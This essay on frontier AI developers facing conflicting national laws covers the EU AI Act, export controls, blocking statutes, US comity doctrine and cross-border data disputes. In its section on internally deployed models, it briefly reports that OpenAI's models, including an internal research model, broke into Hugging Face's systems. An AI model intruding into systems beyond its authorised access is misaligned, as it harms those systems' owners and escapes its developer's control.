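# Frontier AI Developers Under Conflicting National Laws

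## How one AI developer comes under several governments' rules

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each has one home government, but most also sell, employ staff or rent computers in other countries, and each of those countries can impose legal duties on what they do there. These duties usually overlap without much trouble, but occasionally one government requires what another forbids.

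In June 2026 Anthropic, an American company, came close to facing conflicting US and EU laws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company was about to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities. The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*. EU officials raised the matter with the White House. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and ENISA received access in September, Techzine reported. No EU law had yet required Anthropic to give the agency anything, so the conflict was more between the two governments' interests than between their laws.

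### Weights, access and compute

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Laws apply to different parts of such a product. The model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, knows the architecture and has enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Many frontier developers therefore keep the weights on servers they control and sell API access, which they can end at will. The customer sends a request over the network, and the server runs the model and returns only the answer.

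Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, processed in training. A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before release, whereas dangerous abilities may only show up in testing or later.

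### The grounds for reaching a foreign company

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. The power to make rules extends much further and rests on a few recognised grounds.

Territory is the oldest ground for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens on its soil, such as a training run in a Texas data centre or the work of an office in Dublin. Nationality lets a state regulate what its citizens, and companies incorporated under its law, do abroad. The effects ground covers foreign conduct that does substantial harm at home. A US appeals court accepted it in the *Alcoa* case of 1945, about an aluminium cartel that foreign producers had organised in Switzerland, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted a version of it in its 2017 *Intel* judgment.

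A state may also set conditions for selling a product in its market, wherever the maker is based. This resembles territorial jurisdiction, since the sale happens inside the country, but the conditions can govern work done entirely elsewhere, such as how a developer in California tested its model, which makes the rule extraterritorial in practice. A foreign company can avoid such a rule by not selling there, which would not free it from a rule based on nationality.

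The main regimes for frontier models use these grounds in different mixtures.

| Regime | Who comes under it | Ground | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they sit; extra duties where the model carries systemic risk | Sale into the market | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
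| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In practice territory: presence or business in California | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers whose frontier models they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York | Territory and market | Signed December 2025, due to apply from 1 January 2027 |
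| US export law | Anyone who sends controlled US technology abroad, or releases it to a foreign person inside the US | Territory, origin of the technology, nationality of the recipient | In force; the government can also impose a licence duty on a single company |
| Chinese AI and data law | Generative-AI services for the public in mainland China; also foreign firms that handle the data of people in China to sell to them or analyse their behaviour | Territory, market and effects | In force; amended Cybersecurity Law since January 2026 |
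| UK practice | Developers that agree to testing by the AI Security Institute; general data-protection and online-safety law for services with UK users | Consent for the testing, market for the rest | No statute specific to frontier models |

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains its models in Texas, sells API access in Germany and employs a researcher whose only citizenship is Chinese. Its location and nationality put it under US federal and state law, and the EU's AI Act applies because it has German customers. Giving the researcher access to controlled technology may count as an export to China, known as a "deemed export", even if no file leaves the building. Chinese law may not apply to the company at all if it keeps its services out of China. A Chinese developer with customers in Europe, by contrast, cannot avoid China's data rules.

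### When the EU's model rules begin to apply

The AI Act has the widest reach over foreign developers. It covers those who place general-purpose models on the Union market, whether they are based in the EU or in a third country (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028 (European Parliament research briefing, *AI Act*, 2025), but the rules for general-purpose models already apply.

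Whether a developer comes under the EU's rules depends on what it has built and how it supplies it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, though some models that meet these criteria may not qualify and some that don't may. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, and offering it through an API or as a download is enough. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.

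The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks the abilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

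The EU's compute threshold will probably need to change. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, points to "student" models, which acquire much of a larger "teacher" model's ability from its outputs at a fraction of the compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the teacher's compute does not count towards the student's total. More models are also passing the threshold as training runs grow, so it may cover too many models while still missing some capable ones.

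The Act also covers foreign providers of AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot built around a model, if someone uses the system's output in the EU. Slaughter and May observe that, read literally, this rule could bring the original provider into scope because of one AI-generated post made in India and shared in Europe. The Commission has written that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough on its own, but it has not explained how a provider would prove that the use was incidental or unforeseeable. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, another law firm's guide, advises American model providers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. That seems to offer little protection if Europeans use the product anyway, and Slaughter and May read other Commission guidance as suggesting that usage terms may not be enough.

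### Models that a developer never releases

It is harder to say whether the AI Act covers a model that only the developer's own staff use. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and developers now use their strongest models to help build the next ones. California's SB 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but the AI Act has no such express requirement.

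The argument against coverage rests on the wording of Article 2, which applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market *or puts into service*. Putting into service is defined to include supply for the provider's own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. The definition of such a model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Weil's guide therefore answers "Generally, no", unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects individuals' rights.

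Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers arguments on both sides and finds the exclusion narrow. A model is of little use inside a company until it is connected to tools, files and an interface, at which point it forms part of an AI system. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An in-house coding agent open to engineers in a Paris office could therefore bring its model within the Act. Pistillo also argues that if internal general-purpose models and the systems around them were excluded, the Act would govern weaker in-house systems but not the most capable ones.

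The same recital complicates this view because it exempts purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The Commission applies the same test, counting internal use as market placement if either condition fails. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the meaning of "essential". A company could keep selling its current model without the agent that is helping to write the next one, but it might not be able to produce the next one without that agent, and a regulator would presumably ask about this.

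It is also unclear how much of a developer's research falls under Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small laboratory experiments under controlled conditions differently from research that serves a product. On that reading, the exemption covers a small model that researchers train to study a particular failure, but not an agent that speeds up the next commercial release. The analogy is helpful but far from conclusive, because, as Pistillo also notes, the recitals of the EU's data-protection regulation interpret "scientific research" broadly enough to include privately funded technological development.

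The question was still open after the 2026 amendments, and by then it had arisen in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's own report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes that companies cannot assume that what they keep in-house is out of scope. That seems right as a matter of caution. The case for coverage is strong where staff in the EU use the model or where a product sold in Europe depends on it. It is weakest where the weights, staff and outputs all remain outside the EU, since every ground for coverage in Article 2 requires some link to the EU. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

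### Why reach exceeds enforcement

A state can write rules for a company on another continent, but its officials cannot go there and search the company's offices. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers matter to a developer with European customers, subsidiaries and bank accounts. A fine is hard to collect from a company with none of those, because courts in the United States and many other countries decline to enforce foreign penalties. The Commission can still exclude such a company from the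 market, but exclusion works far better on an API than on weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Most of the Commission's leverage comes from a developer's need for access to the EU market. The head of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, told the European Parliament in May that Anthropic would come under her jurisdiction "in order to operate in the EU", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

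The authorised representative narrows the gap somewhat. A provider from outside the EU must appoint one in the Union before it places a general-purpose model on the market, unless the model is free and open-source and carries no systemic risk. Article 54, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the AI Office address the representative instead of the provider on compliance questions. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaching its obligations must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This gives regulators a contact within their own territory and a warning of some suspected breaches, but the model's weights and engineers stay where the developer keeps them.

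Smaller markets have less bargaining power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer and must govern models built by companies they can neither license nor tax. Only 22% of the provisions it identifies are in binding law, and none of the twenty jurisdictions except the EU legally requires a model developer to evaluate its model. In June 2026, by contrast, the United States could enforce its order without another government's help because Anthropic's headquarters and leadership were within reach of American courts.

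A developer first establishes which company in the group trained the model, where the weights are stored, who can use them and from where, what citizenship those people hold, and how much compute the training took. Which rules apply depends on these facts, and can change with a new release or a new office. The developer then checks whether it can obey all of those rules at once, perhaps by adopting the strictest as its general standard or by varying the product from country to country. If it cannot, it has to choose a response, such as asking one government for a licence or an exemption, challenging an order in court, or leaving a market.

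## Telling a real legal conflict from two rules that merely differ

In a true legal conflict, obeying one jurisdiction's law means breaking another's. Most of the rules that apply to a frontier developer differ without conflicting in this way. For example, the EU's compute threshold is lower than California's, but a developer can meet the EU's duties first without breaking Californian law. Companies and governments often use "conflict" more loosely, for rules that are expensive to follow together or that serve opposing policies.

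Four questions, asked in this order, help to tell the difference:

1. Does each rule bind this particular company for this particular act?
2. Can the company satisfy both rules, by following the stricter one, adding the duties together or treating the countries separately?
3. Does either rule allow an exception, or can the company obtain a licence, a waiver or someone's consent?
4. Has either state shown that it will enforce its rule?

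Rules that appear to conflict often do not, because they bind different companies in the same group. For example, Chinese law may forbid a Shanghai subsidiary to hand over its records while an American subpoena is addressed to its parent in California. The rules do conflict if the American court finds that the parent controls those records.

Following the stricter rule works when both rules set minimum standards. But Etemad (2026) warns in *SCITUS*, a compliance framework for Canadian organisations, that a company which meets only the most stringent requirements may overlook duties specific to one jurisdiction. The company can usually meet those duties as well. Neither method helps when one state requires a disclosure that another forbids.

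A law that nobody enforces is still law, so it can conflict with another country's law. Enforcement affects how much risk a company runs by breaking a law, and American judges consider it when deciding how much weight to give a foreign prohibition.

### European platform rules and the FTC's letter

On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about their compliance with foreign laws. The recipients included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to the FTC, and several of them also build advanced AI models. Ferguson cited the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks, and two British laws, the Online Safety Act and the Investigatory Powers Act. The British government had reportedly used the Investigatory Powers Act to demand access to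 Apple users' encrypted data.

Ferguson relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. On this theory, a company deceives Americans if it promises encryption and then weakens it to satisfy a foreign government, and it may deceive them if it censors their posts for the same reason without prominently telling them. Ferguson added that applying foreign speech rules to people outside the foreign country "might be an unfair practice". He announced no cases but asked the companies to arrange meetings with his office by 28 August.

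Suppose a platform must act against a post that is illegal in Germany. The Digital Services Act governs its service to users in the EU, and Section 5 governs its treatment of American consumers. The platform can hide the post in Germany and leave it up in the United States, or it can apply one policy worldwide and tell Americans that a foreign law is the reason for it. The two rules therefore fail the test for a true conflict, although the platform may lose the convenience of a uniform policy. An analysis published by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, identifies the same two ways to avoid FTC scrutiny. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, a note by Ridgway, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises caution before applying uniform content and security policies to Americans.

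A secret foreign order to weaken encryption would be harder to accommodate. Ridgway and colleagues note that the foreign law may bar the company from saying why it changed its security, and a weakness built into a shared system could affect users everywhere. Apple responded to the British demand by withdrawing its advanced encryption service from UK users. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand insofar as it affected Americans' data.

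The encryption part of Ferguson's argument rests on two decades of FTC cases about broken security promises, including one against Zoom in 2021. The censorship part is much weaker. According to IAPP's analysis, the FTC would have to show a legally recognised harm, and the First Amendment protects Americans against censorship by their own government, not by a private platform or a foreign state. An FTC case could also raise a free-speech problem, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as protected expression. The European Commission also rejects the premise that its law requires censorship.

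The letter was part of a wider campaign. Lima-Strong and Jahangir (2025), in *How US Officials Are Pressuring Europe Over Its Platform Regulations*, describe tariff threats, visa restrictions, diplomatic lobbying and congressional subpoenas. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, from entering the United States. That month the US Trade Representative also threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named the French AI developer Mistral among its examples.

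The FTC's letter does not mention the AI Act, and no US federal or state law or trade measure of 2026 appears to penalise compliance with it. The closest extension of the FTC's theory to AI is an executive order of December 2025, which told the agency to explain when Section 5 overrides US state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The agency could try a similar argument against a developer that changed its American product to comply with EU law, but the developer could again vary the product by country. For now, complying with the AI Act may annoy the US government, but it does not appear to break US law.

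### American sanctions and a Chinese order to ignore them

US sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries produced a clearer conflict in 2026. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) had listed the refineries over alleged purchases of Iranian oil. The listing requires Americans to freeze the refineries' property and generally bars them from dealing with the refineries. On 2 May China's Ministry of Commerce ordered that the sanctions "shall not be recognized, enforced, or complied with", in a translation by the Chinese law firm Fangda.

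An American bank whose Shanghai branch holds a deposit for one of the refineries would face a real conflict. US law treats the branch as part of the bank and requires it to freeze the money. The Chinese order covers parties in China and forbids a freeze that implements the American sanctions. The bank cannot satisfy both by following the stricter rule or separating its markets, because both rules apply to the same account. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) calls the result a "genuine two-way compliance conflict" for businesses with operations in China.

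The law firm Squire Patton Boggs suggests that the bank could ask China's commerce ministry for an exemption or OFAC for a licence. Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) describes a European company that suspended a payment because of US sanctions and faced a lawsuit in China in 2024. The dispute ended when OFAC licensed the payment. If neither government grants relief, the bank must break one of the two laws.

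The United States has a long record of penalising banks for sanctions breaches. China's record is shorter, and the size of its fines is uncertain because the 2021 rules behind the order give no amounts. Private lawsuits may be a bigger threat. In February and March 2026 a Chinese energy company, Haiyue, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million after the banks failed to complete a transfer, according to Morrison Foerster. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases. Haiyue is not under US sanctions itself, so banks might be sued by other companies that are not sanctioned.

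Even the first question is harder for a bank in Singapore with no American branch involved. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) interprets the order as binding Chinese parties, including foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreign nationals in China. Stephenson Harwood thinks a Singaporean bank's refusal to deal could also fall within the order. The bank may at least risk a damages suit, and a Chinese judgment could reach its assets in China.

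### How American courts handle foreign prohibitions

In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss holding company sued to recover assets worth more than $100 million that the US government had seized during the Second World War. The government suspected that a German firm controlled the company and asked for records from its Swiss bank. Swiss secrecy law made disclosure a crime, and the Swiss authorities formally confiscated the records but left them at the bank. With waivers from bank customers and consent from the Swiss government, the company was able to produce more than 190,000 documents, but it could not produce them all, and the trial court dismissed its claim.

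The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order to produce the records but reversed the dismissal. It thought the company was well placed to ask its own government for relief, and worried that foreign owners would otherwise use secrecy laws to hide American assets. But the company had tried in good faith to produce the records, and the Court accepted fear of criminal prosecution as "a weighty excuse" for not producing all of them. The missing records could still hurt the company at trial, where it had to prove its claim. The Court also left the government free to show that the company had deliberately arranged its affairs to benefit from Swiss secrecy. A foreign ban may therefore reduce the penalty for disobeying an American order without cancelling the order.

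*Aérospatiale* (1987) arose from the crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa. The manufacturers, which the French state owned, argued that the plaintiffs had to seek evidence through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts ask foreign authorities for help. They also relied on a French statute that prohibited direct disclosure. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that the statute did not remove a US court's power to demand evidence from a party before it. Comity, the respect that courts give to other states' laws and interests, still required an examination of each case. The Court pointed to five factors:

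- the importance of the information to the litigation;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether the party could get it another way;
- how far refusal would undermine important US interests, or disclosure would undermine those of the state where the information is.

Under these factors, a Chinese developer would probably find it easier to resist a demand for all its training records than a request for one safety-test report that the case depended on. But the factors have no fixed weights. Four justices, led by Harry Blackmun, dissented in part, and one reason was that they expected American judges to favour American interests. The Transnational Litigation Blog argues that Blackmun's warnings about how judges would decide these disputes have all come true.

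*Hartford Fire* (1993) made it hard to establish any conflict. American states and private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers of conspiring to restrict insurance in the United States. The reinsurers argued that their conduct was lawful in Britain, which had its own system for regulating them. Even if British law permitted this conduct, it did not require it. According to the case archive Oyez, the Court found no true conflict because the reinsurers could comply with both British law and the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute.

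By that standard, the June 2026 order against Anthropic did not conflict with EU law, which imposed no duty to provide access. Justice Antonin Scalia and three colleagues rejected this narrow test in *Hartford Fire* and would have asked whether applying US law was reasonable, given Britain's interest in the conduct. Their approach accounts for policy clashes that the narrow test ignores, but its results are harder to predict for a company that must act before a judge has weighed those policies.

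A company can still defeat a claim by proving that foreign law compelled its conduct. Chinese vitamin C exporters admitted fixing prices for American buyers but said that their government had required it. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that judges should give respectful consideration to a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it. A federal appeals court then found that Chinese law had required the price-fixing, and in 2021 it ordered the case dismissed on grounds of comity. The exporters succeeded because they could point to a legal duty, and official encouragement alone would probably not have been enough.

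### Why a ban on disclosure is often a weak excuse

A foreign ban on disclosure often fails to block an American court's order to produce documents, because the court has power over the company whatever limits another state places on the documents. The company has also usually chosen to do business in the United States. In *Aérospatiale*, the Supreme Court thought it unfair that a foreign manufacturer might face lighter demands for evidence than its American competitors in the same market.

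Judges also distrust laws whose main purpose is to frustrate foreign proceedings. In *Aérospatiale* the Court treated the French statute as relevant only to the extent that its terms and enforcement showed a genuine interest in keeping particular material secret. A ban that covers almost everything is weak evidence of such an interest, and the threat of punishment is less believable if no one has been prosecuted.

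Even a serious secrecy law may not excuse a company from disclosure if it could avoid the conflict another way. In *Richmark* (1992), a Chinese company refused to disclose its assets to a creditor because of China's state-secrets law. An American appeals court upheld fines of $10,000 a day, partly because the company could have avoided the conflict by paying the judgment or posting a bond. A frontier developer in a similar position would need evidence that it had sought official permission and offered what it could lawfully provide, since a letter quoting the foreign statute would not achieve much by itself.

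### Laws that create conflicts on purpose

A blocking law forbids or penalises complying with certain foreign laws, orders or requests. Some prohibit compliance with foreign sanctions, and others keep evidence or data from foreign authorities. A blocking law can protect a company's bargaining position abroad, but it can also leave the company facing penalties in both countries.

| Law | What it restricts | Lawful way to meet the foreign demand |
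|---|---|---|
| France's 1968 statute, amended in 1980 | Giving commercial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings | A treaty channel, such as the Hague Evidence Convention |
| EU Blocking Statute, 1996 | Compliance with listed US sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran | Authorisation from the European Commission |
| GDPR Article 48 | Recognition and enforcement of foreign orders to hand over personal data | An international agreement, or another ground for transfer in the regulation |
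| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement | Approval from the Chinese authorities |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Giving personal information stored in China to the same bodies | Approval from the Chinese authorities |
| China's 2021 blocking rules | Compliance with foreign measures named in a prohibition order | Exemption from the Ministry of Commerce |

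American courts have given the French statute little weight because France has rarely enforced it. The best-known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, led to a fine of €10,000. Since 2022, companies that receive a foreign request have had to notify a French government office, which gives an opinion within a month on whether the statute applies. That opinion may give an American judge better evidence of a real French interest than the statute's broad text does.

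Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, a foreign order to disclose personal data has no automatic force in the EU unless an international agreement supports it. Even without such an agreement, the company may still be able to send the data if it has a legal basis for doing so and satisfies the regulation's other transfer rules. Article 48 figured in the argument over Microsoft's Irish server.

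China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law require official permission before a company gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. Fines can reach 5 million yuan under the first law, and 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover under the second. A frontier developer with user records or training data in China could face these rules in an American lawsuit or a foreign criminal investigation. The rules do not cover data that the company keeps only outside China, and a true conflict can end if Chinese officials approve the disclosure.

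The EU Blocking Statute shows how awkward such a law can be for the companies it is meant to protect. Linklaters' *The CJEU rules on the interpretation of Article 5* recounts that Telekom Deutschland terminated several contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli Iran after the US put the bank on its sanctions list. The bank sued, arguing that Telekom had unlawfully complied with US sanctions. In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the statute applied even though no US authority had specifically ordered Telekom to comply.

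The Court decided that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests on its face that the company was complying with the listed US laws, the company must prove that it had another reason. Agence Europe's *EU blocking statute can be invoked in civil proceedings* reports that a customer can use the statute to cancel a termination under certain conditions. National judges must then consider whether cancelling the termination would cause disproportionate losses, and whether the company asked the Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions. According to Lupicinio's *JUDGMENT OF THE COURT of JUSTICE ON CASE C-124/20*, the German court that referred the case doubted that permission offered much protection, because the Commission grants it sparingly and a mere risk of economic loss is not enough to obtain it.

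China's 2021 rules resemble the European statute but depend on an order against a particular foreign measure. Under the procedure described in Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese company that faces an improper foreign restriction must report it within 30 days, and the commerce ministry can then issue a prohibition order. The company may apply for an exemption, and a party that suffers losses because someone else obeyed the foreign measure may sue for compensation. The ministry issued its first order only five years later, in the refinery case.

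In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, added regulations known as Order 835, which cover more than sanctions. The justice ministry first used them on 15 May, against an EU investigation into whether foreign subsidies had helped Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The EU had asked Chinese entities and banks for extensive information held in China, and the ministry prohibited people from carrying out those demands or assisting with them. Lawyers disagree about how far the ban extends. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering people and entities within China, while Debevoise notes that the wording covers any organisation or individual and arguably applies abroad.

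China used Order 835 again on 19 August, against an EU investigation into the online retailer JD.com's purchase of the German electronics chain Ceconomy. China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026) lists possible penalties including asset freezes, entry bans and restrictions on data, trade and investment. The law firm Reed Smith adds that conduct that is already a crime under Chinese law can lead to prosecution.

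The ban did not stop the EU from reaching a decision. In November the Commission found that Chinese subsidies to JD.com were liable to distort the EU market and approved the deal with conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk*, 2026). EU subsidy rules allow the Commission to decide on the facts available when a company withholds information. JD.com may also have supplied much of what the Commission needed before August, so the case does not show how a company would fare if it withheld everything.

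A Chinese AI developer could face the same problem if the EU's AI Office asked for technical records held in China. None of the three Chinese orders concerned an AI model, but Morrison Foerster lists AI technology among the sensitive sectors in which Chinese regulators tend to act. On 30 November three US government bodies warned businesses about China's new laws. China's commerce ministry replied that the measures were defensive and drew on other countries' legislation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). The comparison with foreign legislation is fair for the 2021 rules, which, like the EU statute, provide for exemptions and damages claims. Order 835 goes further because it obstructs an investigation that has not yet led to any sanction.

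### How many AI rules truly conflict

Studies of AI regulation give very different impressions of how common conflicts are. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), which examines the accounts and credentials through which AI agents and other software act, describes the EU, US and Chinese frameworks as "fundamentally incompatible" and identifies what it calls irreconcilable conflicts among them. But a company can sometimes comply with all three frameworks even if their purposes are incompatible. If China required a company to register an agent and Europe required it to document the same agent, the company would need two sets of records, and perhaps two versions of the product, but the rules would not truly conflict.

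Etemad's study of Canada finds mostly duties that add to one another. An organisation operating nationally faces five regulatory regimes with different triggers, assessments and deadlines. Etemad reports that separate assessments take 12 to 16 weeks and leave organisations with three to five disconnected sets of documents, and proposes a single catalogue of 57 controls, each matched to the rules it helps satisfy. Etemad works for the company that developed the framework and demonstrates it with illustrative scenarios, so the promised savings need independent testing. The description of these duties as additive is still plausible, because impact assessments, privacy safeguards and human oversight can usually share much of the work.

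Legal conflicts are also easier to resolve within Canada than between countries. Canada's federal and provincial governments share a constitution, and its courts can set aside a provincial law to the extent that it conflicts with a valid federal one. No court has that authority over the United States, the European Union and China. Even so, most of their AI rules require companies to test, document or report something, and a company can usually comply with all of them at some cost. True conflicts are more likely where one government requires a disclosure or service that another prohibits, especially when neither will grant an exception.

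## What past disputes over data held abroad teach

Frontier AI developers have faced few open conflicts between one government's demand for disclosure and another's ban on it. Older technology and finance companies have faced more, mostly over data such as emails on a foreign server, bank messages and encrypted backups. Four of these disputes have produced enough rulings, agreements and regulators' decisions for us to trace them in detail. All four are between the United States and European governments, and two are ongoing.

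### Microsoft's server in Dublin

On 4 December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of an email account that prosecutors wanted for a drugs investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States. The emails were in Dublin, because the company stored mail according to the country each customer gave when signing up, without checking it. Microsoft's staff could have retrieved the emails from the United States, but the company refused and asked the court to cancel the part of the warrant that covered them.

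Prosecutors compared the warrant to a subpoena, which covers any records a company controls, wherever it keeps them. Microsoft replied that Congress had never given American judges the power to order a search in Ireland. It wanted prosecutors to use the mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect evidence. Two judges in New York ruled for the prosecutors, and Microsoft accepted a finding of contempt so that it could appeal.

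In July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not mention data abroad. The court found that the Act's warrant rules mainly protect users' privacy. Microsoft would invade that privacy in Ireland, where it would seize the emails, so enforcing the warrant would mean applying the Act abroad. One of the three judges, Gerard Lynch, agreed with the result but urged Congress to revise the law. Other American judges soon refused to follow the ruling in cases about Google, whose system moved files between countries automatically, so there was no obvious foreign government to ask.

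It was never clear that Irish law forbade what the warrant required. Ireland told the courts that it would consider a treaty request promptly, but did not say that Microsoft would commit an offence by obeying the warrant. The European Commission told the Supreme Court that EU data-protection law governed the transfer and allowed some such transfers if certain conditions were met. Under the narrow test in *Hartford Fire*, Microsoft might have struggled to show a true conflict.

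Congress ended the dispute before the Supreme Court could decide it. The CLOUD Act, which became law on 23 March 2018, requires American providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether it is inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant, and on 17 April the Court declared the old case moot.

The CLOUD Act also dealt with foreign police seeking data held by US companies. American law generally bars US providers from giving the contents of messages to foreign governments, so a British detective who wanted a murder suspect's Gmail messages had to go through the treaty process. A presidential review group estimated in 2013 that this took about ten months on average. The Act lets the US government sign executive agreements under which police in each country can send orders straight to companies in the other. The foreign orders must concern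 serious crime, name a specific person or account, be subject to independent review and avoid targeting Americans or anyone in the United States. An agreement may neither require companies to be able to decrypt data nor forbid them from decrypting it.

The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and one with Australia in January 2024. The US Justice Department told Congress that in the first two years of the British agreement, Britain sent about 20,000 orders to American companies and the United States sent 63 to British ones. Britain needed the agreement more, since most of the services its suspects used were American.

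The CLOUD Act may have made the conflict worse for data in the EU. It removed the doubt about whether American law required Microsoft to hand over data stored in Ireland, and two months later the GDPR, which limits transfers in response to foreign orders, began to apply. A provider can ask an American court to cancel an order if complying would break the law of a country that has an executive agreement with the United States, but neither Ireland nor the EU had one. Without such an agreement, the provider must rely on the ordinary comity factors. European data-protection authorities concluded in 2019 that a CLOUD Act warrant would rarely be enough on its own to justify a transfer under the GDPR.

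### Transfers from the EU to the United States

In 2013, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States, relying on Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. EPIC's *Ireland Fines Meta €1.2 Billion, Orders Halt of Personal Data Transfers* (2023) traces the resulting dispute over ten years.

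EU law generally allows companies to send personal data abroad only where it will have protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires communications companies to give intelligence agencies the messages of foreigners abroad whom the agencies target. Facebook could promise its European users better protection, but its promises did not bind the agencies.

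The EU and the United States have tried three times to solve this with a framework under which American companies commit to privacy standards and the European Commission declares the protection adequate. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two, Safe Harbor in 2015 (*Schrems I*) and Privacy Shield in 2020 (*Schrems II*). According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), US surveillance practices fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress in both cases. After *Schrems II*, companies' main alternative was the Commission's standard contractual clauses, but a company using these template contracts had to check whether foreign law let the recipient keep its promises. If the law did not, the company had to add safeguards or stop the transfer.

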